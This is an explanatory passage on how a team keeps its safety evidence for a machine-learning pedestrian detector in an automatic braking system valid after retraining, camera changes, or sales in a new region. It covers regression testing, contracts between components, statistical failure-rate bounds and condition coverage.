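A detector retrained to handle snow may have become worse at dusk. Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression testing after every such change, to check that the new version still performs as well as the old one. They recommend releasing the new version to a limited number of users first. An alarm threshold based on learned confidence also needs recalibration whenever the model changes, because an outdated threshold could fail unnoticed.

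A new camera can have the same effect without any retraining, because it alters every picture the detector receives. The environment can change too. Lanus and Freeman describe a network that learned to recognise aircraft in images of Southern California and did worse in Northern California. A network trained on the northern images did no worse when researchers moved it south. The northern images' coverage of the pairs of conditions found in the south was 10 per cent higher than the southern images' coverage of those found in the north. Comparing the two sets of pairs before the move would have revealed the risk. Retraining with a few northern images, chosen from this comparison to supply the missing pairs, also worked better than adding the same number at random.

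The braking team need not discard everything after a change:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence the team can reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained detector | all results that depended on the old detector; alarm thresholds | brake tests; recorded pictures, as inputs for new tests |
| New camera | detector results, and many of the recorded pictures | brake tests; tests of the hand-written program with correct detections |
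| Sales in a new region | estimates of how often conditions occur; results for anything that looks different there | results for combinations that also occur there and look the same |

Zheng and colleagues offer a general rule for reuse, in which engineers write a contract for each component, listing the conditions it assumes and the properties its output must have. If a new component meets the same contract, and its outputs keep the same meaning for the other parts, the engineers need not verify the whole system again. Suppose the contract requires the detector to report any visible pedestrian at 25 metres within a tenth of a second. Tests showing that the car stops after such a report remain valid for any detector that meets the contract. This saves track time, but the team must still test a retrained detector to establish that it meets the contract.

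### Moving conditions between regions

The Department of Defense expects testing to continue after a system enters service, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular exercises in realistic scenarios, and red teams, groups that deliberately try to make the system fail. This testing costs money for as long as the system is in use and can disrupt normal operation. It also raises privacy concerns. For the braking system, for example, it would involve footage of people who never agreed to be filmed.

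Field data can mislead a team that counts only collisions. If 2,000 encounters with pedestrians in fog pass without a collision, the drivers may have done all the braking. The team needs to know whether the detector marked each pedestrian while there was still time to stop. If it did so in all 2,000 encounters, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on its failure rate in that kind of fog. The team could then move the detector's part of the claim towards the known-acceptable region, but it would still need runs with the brakes connected.

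The team should set the rules for such moves in advance. At dusk, one collision in 500 comparable runs would leave the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.95 per cent, just within the requirement. Two would raise it to 1.26 per cent and return the combination to the unknown region, although they would not show that the car is unacceptable. If the makers fix the fault on unlit roads, that row should likewise move from known-unacceptable to unknown, and become known-acceptable only after new tests. Waymo's return to freeways after its June update shows the risk of trusting a repair too soon.

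The team can also use field reports to find what is missing from the table. If saved pictures repeatedly contain people on electric scooters, the team can add them as a sixth kind of pedestrian. This creates 45 new untested pairs, so pairwise coverage falls from 100 to about 96 per cent even though the car has not changed.
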